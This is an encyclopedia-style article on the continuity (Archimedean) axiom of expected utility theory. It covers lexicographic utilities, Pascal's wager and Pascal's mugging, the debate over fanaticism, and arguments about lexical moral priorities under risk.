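# The continuity (Archimedean) axiom and the case against lexical priorities

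## The continuity axiom and utility theory without it (from 1944)

The continuity axiom, or Archimedean axiom, is one of four conditions on preferences from which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory in 1944. Informally, it holds that no outcome is so good or so bad that every chance of it, however small, outweighs everything else. Someone who would refuse even the remotest risk of death for a small pleasure violates the axiom, and so does a moral theory that puts avoiding killing before every other good, whatever the odds. Philosophers call such a ranking a lexical priority, meaning that no amount of the lower consideration can outweigh the higher one. Defenders of the axiom think such priorities become untenable when outcomes are uncertain. Others regard the axiom as a mathematical convenience that rational agents have little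 reason to obey. The dispute arises in the philosophy of infinite stakes and the ethics of risk, and since 2022 also in the design of AI agents.

### The four axioms and the representation theorem

The theory deals with preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability; a sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Lotteries can also be prizes in other lotteries. If X and Z are lotteries and p is a probability, the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In the usual notation, X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, X ~ Y that the agent is indifferent, and X ≽ Y that one or the other holds. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

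1. Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
2. Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
3. Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
4. Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers. Continuity means that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then however good X or bad Z is, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of Z is small enough, and worse than Y when the chance of X is small enough. Some authors instead require that some mixture of X and Z be exactly as good as Y, which is equivalent if the other three axioms hold.

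Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome o a single real number u(o), such that X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)u(o). Here p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X, so each sum is a probability-weighted average of utilities. An agent with such preferences is an expected-utility maximizer, even if the agent never calculates anything. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen arbitrarily, as on a temperature scale.

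Continuity lets a single number represent the value of each outcome. To construct the utility function u, let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with utilities 1 and 0. For an outcome B between them, independence makes the mixture pA + (1 − p)C better as p rises, and continuity ensures that at some p the mixture is exactly as good as B. That p is the utility of B. Independence then lets us replace B in any lottery with this mixture, so every lottery reduces to an overall chance of A, which is its expected utility. Now suppose that continuity fails because B, though worse than A, is better than every mixture that gives C any chance. The utility of B would then have to exceed every number below 1 and still be less than 1, which is impossible for a real number.

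### Two candy bars and sudden death

The economist Armen Alchian supplied the standard illustration in 1953, and Gustafsson takes it up. An agent prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death. That ranking by itself raises no difficulty, since numbers such as 2, 1 and −999,998 reproduce it. With these utilities, a gamble that brings death with probability p and two bars otherwise has an expected utility of

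2(1 − p) − 999,998p = 2 − 1,000,000p.

One bar for certain has a utility of 1, so the agent takes the gamble whenever the risk of death is below one in a million. More generally, if death has a utility of −D, the agent accepts any risk below 1/(2 + D). A large D makes this threshold tiny but never zero.

Alchian's agent won't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This differs from an extreme dislike of death, because no finite D produces it. The agent prefers two bars to one and one bar to death, but doesn't prefer any mixture of two bars and death to one bar, however small the chance of death, so the first half of continuity fails.

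Gustafsson shows that, when the other three axioms hold, every violation of continuity takes one of two forms. Either the middle option beats every mixture of the best and the worst, as with the candy bars, or every such mixture beats the middle option. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, proves that, given independence and a complete and transitive ranking, an agent who violates continuity in one of these ways also violates it in the other. For example, suppose the candy-bar agent already faces an even chance of death and will get one bar if it survives. Getting two bars if it survives would be an improvement, but any chance, however slight, of swapping the whole gamble for one bar in perfect safety would be a greater improvement, because it lowers the risk of death. Every mixture of the safe bar and the original gamble therefore beats the gamble with two bars, which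 is the second form of violation.

### Hausner's theorem

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of the theory if one drops continuity and keeps the other three axioms. Agents still rank lotteries by expected utility, but the utility of an outcome is now a vector, a list of numbers in order of priority. To find the expected utility of a lottery, one averages each place of the list separately. One then compares the resulting lists lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words. The list (u₁, …, u_d) is greater than (v₁, …, v_d) if u_k is greater than v_k at the first place k where they differ. This is lexicographic expected utility, and the ordinary theory is the case in which the list has one place.

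The candy bar example needs only two places. Let death have utility (−1, 0), one bar (0, 1) and two bars (0, 2). A gamble that gives death with probability p and two bars otherwise has expected utility (−p, 2(1 − p)). For any p above zero, the gamble is worse than one bar for certain, because −p is less than 0. Raising the prize to a billion bars doesn't change this, because it affects only the second place.

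The general proof is just as short. Let h be an outcome with utility (a, s) and let b be an outcome with utility (c, t), where a is greater than c. The rival is a sure outcome (c, N), equal to b at the first level and as good as one likes at the second. A lottery that gives h with probability p and b otherwise has a first place of

pa + (1 − p)c = c + p(a − c),

which is greater than c for every positive p. The comparison ends there, before s, t or N can count. Any positive chance of a gain at the first level therefore outweighs every gain at the second, including a certain one. Anyone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence, and who holds that one good has lexical priority over another, is committed to this consequence.

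Economists have found uses for such preferences. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, describe John Chipman's model of an investor who dreads ruin. The investor has two utilities, the first of which is 0 for ruin and 1 for any other level of wealth, while the second rises with wealth. The investor minimizes the probability of ruin and considers expected wealth only when choosing between gambles with exactly the same probability of ruin.

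No formula can combine the two places into one number that preserves their lexical order for all pairs of real numbers. For every real x, such a formula would have to give (x, 0) and (x, 1) different numbers, leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x could not overlap, and each would contain a rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of x but only countably many rational numbers.

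The number of places the list needs depends on the number of outcomes. With n outcomes, as Blume and colleagues explain, the list needs at most n − 1 places, because the lotteries over those outcomes form a space of n − 1 dimensions. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite. For example, an agent might care first about the chance of outcome 1, then about the chance of outcome 2, and so on without end. This agent satisfies the three axioms, but no finite list can represent its infinite series of absolute priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states Hausner's theorem with a finite list for any set of outcomes, which is too strong. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, prove a version of the theorem that covers infinite sets of outcomes, and show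 that the places can come in any linear order.

A list of utilities can be finite even when there are infinitely many outcomes, since an ordinary utility function for money has one place and covers infinitely many possible sums. But a finite list does require some further assumption. Peter Fishburn, whose *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derived the hierarchy of utilities more directly than Hausner had, used an extra axiom to limit the number of levels. Nakamura objects that this axiom does not refer directly to preferences, and replaces it with one that does, which allows at most n − 1 successive failures of continuity along a descending chain of lotteries. Together with the other three axioms, this condition is equivalent to a representation with at most n places. For n = 1 it reduces to ordinary continuity.

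### Infinitesimals and lexicographic probabilities

Another approach keeps a single utility per outcome but allows infinitesimals. The name "Archimedean" comes from a property of the real numbers: for any positive number r, some whole number n makes nr greater than 1. A positive infinitesimal ε lacks this property because it is smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Writing the pair (a, b) as a + bε makes the usual order of these numbers match the lexicographic order of the pairs. If a candy bar has utility ε and death has utility −1, no positive real probability of death is small enough to justify risking it for the candy bar. In units of ε, death has infinite negative utility, so infinite utilities can also represent this kind of priority.

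McCarthy and colleagues define an infinitesimal difference without any special numbers. The difference between S and T is infinitesimal relative to that between X and Y if, for every ε above 0 and up to 1, a chance ε of X rather than Y outweighs the remaining chance 1 − ε of S rather than T. If X is one candy bar, Y is death, S is two bars and T is one bar, this condition describes the candy-bar agent's refusal to accept any chance of death for a second bar.

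Probabilities can also be infinitesimal. In *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, Hammond (1997) argues against using the full system of "hyperreal" numbers for these probabilities, because its construction depends on the axiom of choice and many of its members match no intuitive notion of a vanishingly small probability. Hammond instead starts from the smallest number system that contains the real numbers and one basic infinitesimal, then extends it so that suitable sequences have limits. Expected utilities in that system again rank options lexicographically.

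Lexicographic probabilities put the hierarchy in the agent's beliefs rather than in its utilities. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) give each outcome a single real-valued utility and the agent a ranked series of probability distributions. The agent computes expected utility under the first distribution and consults the second only to break a tie. In their example of a die, the first distribution gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges probability 1/12, so landing on an edge is possible but infinitely less likely than landing on a face. One bet pays v dollars on face 1, and another pays one dollar on face 2 or on any edge. The agent takes the first bet if v is above 1 and the second otherwise. At v = 1 the bets tie under the first distribution, and the edges break the tie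 in favor of the second bet. No value of v makes the agent indifferent, so continuity fails.

Lexicographic probabilities have nearly the opposite practical effect to a lexical priority among outcomes. With lexicographic utilities, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a first-level loss decides a choice, whereas an agent with lexicographic probabilities trades all outcomes against one another at finite rates, and some remote events almost never affect its choices. Blume and colleagues developed the theory mainly for games, where a player needs beliefs about what follows if an opponent makes a move the player had been sure they would not make.

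### Is the axiom merely technical?

Continuity has long had a lower standing than the other axioms. Blume and colleagues, in their 1989 overview, cite the complaint that economists assumed it more for mathematical convenience than because people behave that way. McCarthy and colleagues report that writers often present it as a "merely technical" condition, and repeat a common counterexample in which a rational person refuses to trade a comfortable life for any gamble between an extra dollar and death by torture. Uyanik and Khan (2021), in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, object to the "technical" label, pointing out that economists use several different continuity conditions and that these have consequences for behaviour. For example, Samuel Eilenberg proved in 1941 that if an agent's preferences are continuous over a connected set of options, and the agent strictly ranks every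 two distinct options, then the preferences must be transitive.

Bauch (2025), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, shows that with finitely many prizes, the other three axioms imply continuity if the agent is indifferent among enough lotteries. The lotteries over three prizes form a triangle with a prize at each corner. If an agent is indifferent between two different lotteries, independence makes all lotteries on the line through them equally good, and the same holds along each parallel line. These lines fill the triangle, which makes the agent an expected-utility maximizer. With three prizes, a single case of indifference is therefore enough to imply continuity. With more prizes, the agent must be indifferent among enough lotteries to span a hyperplane, which for four prizes means three lotteries that do not lie on one line. The result depends on independence, since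 Bauch describes a ranking that violates continuity despite having plenty of indifference. That ranking is lexicographic except that it treats all lotteries with exactly a 50% chance of the first prize as equally good.

The candy-bar agent fits this result. It compares lotteries over death, one bar and two bars first by the risk of death and then by the chance of two bars. Two lotteries that match on both are the same lottery, so the agent is never indifferent between different ones. If it were indifferent between even one such pair, independence would commit it to accepting some risk of death for the second bar. With three bars as a fourth prize, one case of indifference would no longer be enough, because the agent could be indifferent between two bars for certain and an even chance of one or three, and still refuse every risk of death.

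So it is wrong to call the axiom "merely technical", because in this setting it amounts to a willingness to make trade-offs across the whole range of prizes, which a believer in lexical priorities denies. Bauch's theorem leaves open whether that denial is irrational, but it does give continuity a test that the axiom alone lacks. If an agent satisfies the other axioms, a single tie among three prizes can prove that continuity holds. No finite series of refusals can prove a violation, since a refusal at odds of one in a billion also fits an agent whose utility for death is below minus a billion.

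## Infinite stakes, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism (from 2003)

The candy-bar agent violates continuity because of an outcome it dreads, but an agent can also violate the axiom because of a prize. The oldest example is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager. Pascal argued that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should try to believe in God, because a believer might gain an infinitely happy life and can lose only finite worldly goods.

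### Pascal's Wager

Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, restates the argument in terms of expected utility. Let p be the probability that God exists, let salvation have utility ∞, and let the other outcomes have finite utilities f₁, f₂ and f₃. Wagering for God then has an expected utility of

p·∞ + (1 − p)f₁ = ∞,

while wagering against God has an expected utility of pf₂ + (1 − p)f₃, which is finite. The size of p makes no difference so long as it is above zero.

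An agent with these utilities violates continuity, as Hájek explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. Suppose the agent prefers salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires some gamble between salvation and nothing to be worse than the dollar, but this agent prefers every gamble with a positive chance of salvation to the dollar. This is awkward for Pascal's argument, which relies on the rule of maximizing expected utility, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports that rule only for agents who satisfy continuity. The decision theorists Richard Jeffrey and Edward McClennen (1994) considered infinite utility a suspect notion. Hájek does not reject the Wager on this ground. His 2003 paper does not discuss the axiom, and in 1997 he argued that rationality does not require continuity.

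Hájek objects instead that the argument is invalid. A person could toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is half of ∞ plus half of something finite, which is ∞. The same goes for wagering for God only if a particular lottery ticket wins. Even going for a beer has infinite expected utility, because someone who does so has some chance of ending up a believer. Every action therefore has the same expected utility, and the argument doesn't favor wagering for God over any other.

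George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing whatever gives the highest probability of the infinite prize. Roy Sorensen called this rule ad hoc, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Bartha (2007) has since given it the kind of foundation that expected utility theory has. Another solution is to replace ∞ with a utility that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1. Hájek suggests the infinite number ω from John Conway's system of surreal numbers, in which ω/2 is less than ω. He also suggests a two-place lexicographic utility. Salvation scores 1 in the first place and everything else scores 0, so wagering outright for God scores p there and the coin-toss plan only p/2. With surreal utilities, someone who gives God's existence the infinitesimal probability 1/ω may still have reason not to wager, because ω × 1/ω is only 1, which worldly goods may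 exceed. With the lexicographic utility, even an infinitesimal chance of salvation is decisive. Frederik Herzberg (2011) constructed another valid version of the wager with hyperreal utilities.

These repairs imply that something could be better than salvation. Pascal thought of salvation as the best possible thing, and wrote that adding a unit to infinity adds nothing to it. But if salvation has utility ω, something else could have the greater utility ω + 1, and if utilities are lists, one can always add a new first place in which some greater reward scores 1 and salvation scores 0. Hájek sees no way for a utility to stay the same when one adds to it and yet fall when one halves it. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, report two replies. Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers (2019) find it much more plausible that one should prefer a 0.9 chance of an infinite good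 to a 0.1 chance than that salvation is the best possible thing. Sylvia Wenmackers points out that larger numbers on a utility scale need not correspond to any actual rewards. The implication matters more to Pascal's theology than to decision theory, since someone who gives one good lexical priority over another can accept that something else could be better than both.

### Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg gamble

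One can also state the Wager with a finite utility for salvation. Of all the people who will ever give God's existence a positive real probability, someone gives it the smallest, and a large enough finite utility would outweigh worldly goods even for that person. Hájek and Jackson observe that this version does not violate continuity.

Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) applies similar reasoning to a robbery. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a much larger reward later. If Pascal thinks the chance of getting the reward is one in a quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise something more than a quadrillion times as valuable as the wallet. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility has no upper limit will then hand over the wallet, unless its confidence in the promise falls as fast as the promise grows.

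Fanaticism is the general principle that, for any sure finite good and any positive probability, some larger finite good at that probability is better. The larger good can depend on the probability, so fanaticism doesn't imply the kind of continuity violation in which a single prize beats the sure good at every positive probability. Let the sure good have utility s and getting nothing have utility 0. If utility is unbounded, then for every positive probability p there is a prize with utility above s/p, so the agent is fanatical. But a prize with finite utility v is worse than the sure good once its probability falls below s/v, so whatever finite reward the mugger promises, Pascal should keep his wallet if the probability of getting it is low enough. Over lotteries with finitely many outcomes, an agent with unbounded real-valued utility is therefore fanatical and still satisfies continuity.

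This changes once we allow lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if this happens on toss n. The expected utility is

½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite limit. Now take any positive probability q and consider a mixture that gives the St Petersburg gamble with probability q and nothing otherwise. It is at least as good as a shortened version that pays only if heads comes up within the first N tosses, because it never pays less. The shortened version has an expected utility of qN, which is greater than s whenever N is above s/q. By transitivity, the full mixture is better than the sure good for every positive q. The agent prefers the St Petersburg gamble to the sure good, and the sure good to nothing, but no mixture of the gamble and nothing is worse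 than the sure good, so continuity fails.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this point back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965. It means that an agent with unbounded utility treats the gamble much as Pascal treats salvation, even though every possible payoff is finite. Bounded utility removes the problem, because no gamble can then have infinite expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer who wants to satisfy continuity for infinite gambles too must therefore have bounded utility.

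### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas show that it is hard either to accept such a limit or to do without one. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, which looks like a good deal. The person dies that night after making 50,000 trades, holding a ticket that had a probability below 10⁻²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

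Someone who thinks each ticket better than the one before must, by transitivity, think the last better than the first. Since the same reasoning works for any starting payoff and any final probability, this leads to fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternative is timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the size of a payoff can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Anyone who rejects both must deny transitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas largely set aside. For expected-utility maximizers, timidity amounts to utility that is bounded above, but the trilemma assumes neither expected utility theory nor continuity.

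Fanaticism about finite goods also leads to infinity obsession, the ranking of every positive probability of an infinite payoff above any sure finite payoff. Given a sure finite payoff x and a positive probability p, a fanatic prefers some finite payoff y at probability p to x. An infinite payoff at probability p is at least as good as y at probability p, because it is never worse, so by transitivity it is better than x. Beckstead and Thomas note that infinity obsession violates continuity. They strengthen the result by adding the principle that A is better than B if it is at least as good supposing that some event happens and better supposing that it does not. It follows that a higher chance of the infinite payoff, with nothing otherwise, is better than a lower chance with any finite payoff otherwise, so the chance of the infinite payoff has lexical priority over finite payoffs.

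Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who are correctly almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If these people were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for such payoffs instead of building a utopia. Today the obsession might change our choices less, because the survival and flourishing of future generations would serve both finite and infinite goals. But it would change our reasons for those choices, so that our main reason to avoid smoking, for example, would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value.

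### The costs of bounded utility and of fanaticism

Bounded utility makes people extremely cautious once they are near the limit. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to the limit, and a coin toss will give someone those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Increasing the prize to 10⁸⁰ years would not be worth one extra second of misery on tails.

Timidity also makes choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare three lotteries over the number of additional happy lives:

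| Lottery | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n | 0 | 0 |
| B | n | n | 0 |
| C | n + N | 0 | 0 |

Let q be less than a trillionth of p, and N a trillion times n. A timid agent must hold that in some such case C is no better than B, because C's slightly lower probability of success outweighs its enormous gain in lives. But suppose the n lives in the first column would exist in another galaxy whatever the agent does. Lottery A is then what happens if the agent creates no lives. B adds n lives with probability q, while C adds a trillion times as many lives with more than a trillion times the probability. It is hard to believe that C is not better.

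Even timid agents favor some long shots. In a utopia with an apparently happy history, the value of the world may already be near its limit, so further benefits to everyone alive would add almost nothing. An agent with bounded utility might then choose an act that helps only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a miserable past is true, over one that benefits everyone alive. Ignoring small probabilities, except to break ties, works no better. A chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that fell just below the threshold would be no better than a very slightly higher chance, just above it, of creating one life.

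Fanatics face another problem besides infinity obsession. They can build a generalized St Petersburg gamble by choosing payoffs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, such that a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ is always better than getting the previous payoff for sure. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than every one of its possible outcomes, so whatever the player wins, they would rather trade it for a new gamble of the same kind. Yet the new gamble is no better than the original was before the player knew its result. This violates the principle that one lottery is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other.

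Beckstead and Thomas do not settle on either side, but they argue that uncertainty about which moral theory is true favors fanaticism if an agent combines the theories by expected utility. On modest assumptions, the agent's overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory, so a single theory with unbounded utilities makes the sum unbounded, however little credence the agent gives it.

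### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* accepts the fanatical side. His main example is a choice between giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and giving it to research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He assumes that betterness is transitive and satisfies Stochastic Dominance, rather than relying on expected value theory. Under Stochastic Dominance, one lottery is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

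Wilkinson's first argument resembles the devil's trades. It relies on Minimal Tradeoffs, the principle that a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for reducing its probability by some fixed proportion. Accepting enough of these trades leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson concedes that opponents may reject Minimal Tradeoffs, so he turns to Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying all the values in two lotteries by the same positive number does not change their ranking.

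Suppose that no prize, however large, is better at some tiny probability than getting a value v for sure. If some prize at that probability is better than a smaller sure value, then scaling up both options until the smaller value reaches v changes their ranking, which violates Scale Independence. If no prize at that probability is better than any positive sure value, however small, then between that probability and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a minute prize at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks both results are more absurd than fanaticism.

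Wilkinson criticizes this "discontinuity" but neither assumes nor names the continuity axiom. He also acknowledges that fanaticism can make a lottery's value change radically when the probability of a prize rises from zero to some tiny amount. He finds this less worrying, because moving from zero to a positive probability is a change of kind, whereas moving between two positive probabilities is a change of degree. Infinite stakes violate continuity at zero, so his criticism does not support the axiom in that case.

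Wilkinson's remaining arguments concern events that a choice cannot affect. According to Background Independence, adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change their ranking. Someone who denies this must sometimes study ancient Egypt to find out which option is better today. But opponents of fanaticism face a similar problem even if they accept Background Independence. Let B be the unknown value of past events, and compare a sure value v with a prize V at probability ε. For any total u, the sure value raises the probability of reaching u by

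P(u − v ≤ B < u),

and the long shot raises it by

ε·P(u − V ≤ B < u).

If B is spread widely enough, with suitably heavy tails, and V is large enough, the long shot gives the greater increase. Stochastic Dominance then implies that the long shot is better once we include the uncertain past, even if it was no better when we left the past out.

The Indology argument adds the assumption that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilization and that years of study could remove it. Opponents of fanaticism who accept Background Independence know that, whatever they discover, they will consider the long shot no better than the sure value. Yet they must prefer the long shot until they do the research. Wilkinson considers this inconsistency the worst consequence of rejecting fanaticism.

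### Russell's objection and Wilkinson's reply

Fanatics have the same inconsistency. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that the Indology argument relies on the principle that if X would be no better than Y given any answer to some question, then X is no better than Y now. Let X and Y be independent generalized St Petersburg gambles, with slightly higher payoffs for X, so that X is better by Stochastic Dominance. With suitable payoffs, every possible result of X is still worse than the gamble Y. A fanatic therefore prefers X while knowing that they will prefer Y once they learn what X pays. Given Stochastic Dominance, the principle refutes fanaticism, so the premises of the Indology argument contradict one another.

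A related problem affects the argument from distant galaxies. Its appeal comes from Separability, the principle that adding the same background lottery to two options does not change their ranking. Suppose H gives a St Petersburg gamble if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while T does the reverse. H and T are equally good. Now let the background be another copy of H, using the same coin and the same tosses. H plus the background pays nothing half the time. T plus the background has the same probabilities of the same payoffs, except that it pays 2 instead of nothing. It is therefore better than H plus the background, so Separability fails.

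Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. Separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes is consistent with Stochastic Dominance and, with some further assumptions, still leads to fanaticism. He also shows why bounded utility is hard to combine with Background Independence. If n happy lives have utility −2⁻ⁿ, adding more happy lives multiplies all expected utilities by the same positive factor, so rankings don't change. But if we extend the formula to unhappy lives by letting n be negative, utility falls without limit. The agent is then fanatical about losses and will accept a guaranteed serious loss to avoid a tiny risk of a sufficiently greater one.

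*Egyptology and Fanaticism* replies by restricting Separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options. This excludes Russell's counterexample, because H is not independent of itself, but still covers ancient history. The restricted principle and Stochastic Dominance together imply fanaticism, and Wilkinson finds no contradiction. He supports the restriction with a narrow principle about learning. It applies only when every answer to a question would leave the agent with the same two lotteries, apart from a constant added to all their outcomes. If the agent would rank them the same way whatever the answer, the agent should rank them that way now. The principle does not apply to Russell's pair of St Petersburg gambles, because each result leaves the agent with a different comparison.

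The reply saves the argument, but some people will reject its implications. Wilkinson acknowledges that his restricted Separability and Stochastic Dominance together imply almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, and so rule out nearly all risk aversion about moral value. An agent who maximizes a bounded utility of total value can also accept the principle about learning and still deny Background Independence, but then a known and unalterable past can affect which option is best today. Russell describes how to avoid this by giving nearby and distant events separate bounded utilities and adding them. But then a large loss nearby may outweigh any improvement in a distant galaxy, however vast.

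## The case against lexical priorities under risk (from 2006)

Many ordinary moral theories contain lexical priorities, not just exotic cases like Pascal's infinite prize. Immanuel Kant held that one must always keep a promise, however much good breaking it might do. Elizabeth Anscombe thought it was always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. On the usual reading of John Stuart Mill, no amount of sensory pleasure is worth as much as the pleasures of the intellect. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser goods could make up for the loss of one of "the best things in life", such as Mozart's music.

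These views are clear about choices whose results the agent knows, but not about choices that carry only a chance of breaking a promise or punishing the innocent. Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem for absolute prohibitions. In their example, the only way to save several people is to kill a skier who may be endangering them unintentionally. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the objection to every theory that contains a lexical priority, including theories about which goods to promote.

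### Huemer's three options

Suppose an act would produce a great deal of some lesser good but had a probability p of violating a lexically prior requirement. A defender of the priority can say that the act is wrong whenever p is above zero. Lexicographic expected utility implies this, since any first-level risk outweighs every second-level gain. But almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so a Kantian who takes this view must condemn nearly every act. A follower of Parfit would have to spend all charitable funds on training artists, because anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece.

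The defender can instead tolerate any risk short of certainty, provided the act does enough good. But then the priority hardly ever matters, because almost nothing is certain.

The remaining option is a risk threshold. Let it be 10%, and suppose that two acts each have an independent 9% risk of violating the requirement. Each does enough good to be permissible, whether or not the agent also performs the other. But the probability of at least one violation if the agent performs both is

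1 − 0.91² = 0.1719,

or 17.19%, which is over the threshold. The agent may do either act but not both. Huemer thinks this breaks a plausible principle, "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if A is appropriate whether or not one does B, and B is appropriate whether or not one does A, then doing both is appropriate. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb with two wires, where cutting either wire makes the bomb safe and cutting both sets it off.

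If the priority is a reason to do something, the conflict is reversed. Suppose a donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to continue their work. Each has a 9% chance of producing a masterpiece with the money. Considered separately, each gift falls below the threshold, so the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together have a 17.19% chance of producing at least one masterpiece, which no amount of poverty relief can outweigh. Making both gifts is therefore the best use of the money, even though each is a mistake when considered separately.

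### Adding up the risks

One response is to apply the threshold to the total risk of everything an agent does, so that the second 9% risk is wrong if the agent has already taken the first. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, or 0.01%. Even at this apparently strict standard, after 1,054 convictions at that level of doubt, the chance of having punished an innocent person is above 10%. A large society could therefore have almost no criminal justice system. It is also unclear whose risks to add. If each jury must count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises with every trial. If jurors count only their own, someone who has served before may need stronger evidence than a fellow juror who has not.

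Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply to Smith and Jackson that moral constraints protect individual people, so we need not add up the risks to different people. On this view, a court system is acceptable if each defendant's risk of wrongful punishment is low enough. Huemer tests a rule of this kind with a soldier who can end a just war in three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building of 500 people, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. With a 10% threshold for each person, the rule forbids only the shooting, because no one else's risk exceeds 10%. It therefore permits an act that is certain to kill a million innocent people, as long as the city is chosen at random.

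Prohibiting only intentional harm to the innocent does not help either, even if people know their own intentions, because an agent can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The same three options then apply.

Huemer's solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen has weight W, a probability p of that violation has weight pW. Provided each violation counts separately, two 9% risks together have weight 0.18W. So if the benefits of each act outweigh 0.09W, the benefits of both outweigh the combined risk. W can be large enough that only extreme circumstances justify a violation that is sure to happen.

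### Lee-Stronach's richer decision rules

Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance about risk if their defenders make better use of decision theory. A lexical theory ranks considerations but leaves open how to represent them in a decision problem. Critics often give the higher consideration infinite value, but this is only one possible model. It makes all acts with any chance of causing a death equally permissible, the same defect that Hájek found in Pascal's Wager.

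Lexicographic utilities avoid it. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, imagines an official who gives pedestrians' safety lexical priority over passengers' enjoyment and must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars. There is a 5% chance that pedestrians will be careless. If they are, safety scores −1,000 with the higher limit and −2 with the present one. Otherwise it scores 0. Enjoyment scores 1 with the higher limit and −1 with the present one. The expected utilities for safety and enjoyment are therefore (−50, 1) with the higher limit and (−0.1, −1) with the present one, so the official should keep the present limit, even though both options put lives at risk.

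This answers part of Huemer's objection to tolerating no risk. If every option carries some risk of a violation, the agent chooses the one that does best by the higher consideration, so at least one option is still permissible. Lee-Stronach thinks even apparently absolute theories can accept this. Someone forced to play Russian roulette on another person with either five or six bullets should choose five, though both acts are wrongful.

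But lexicographic utilities still let a tiny risk of death outweigh any amount of enjoyment, so Lee-Stronach adds a threshold based on odds. The official ignores any possibility that is much less likely than the most likely one, say by odds of less than 1 to 99, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The right threshold in each context is the one that would lead to the best expected results as a general policy, given the stakes and the official's limited time and information. Lee-Stronach concedes that the original problem may return for agents better able to handle tiny probabilities.

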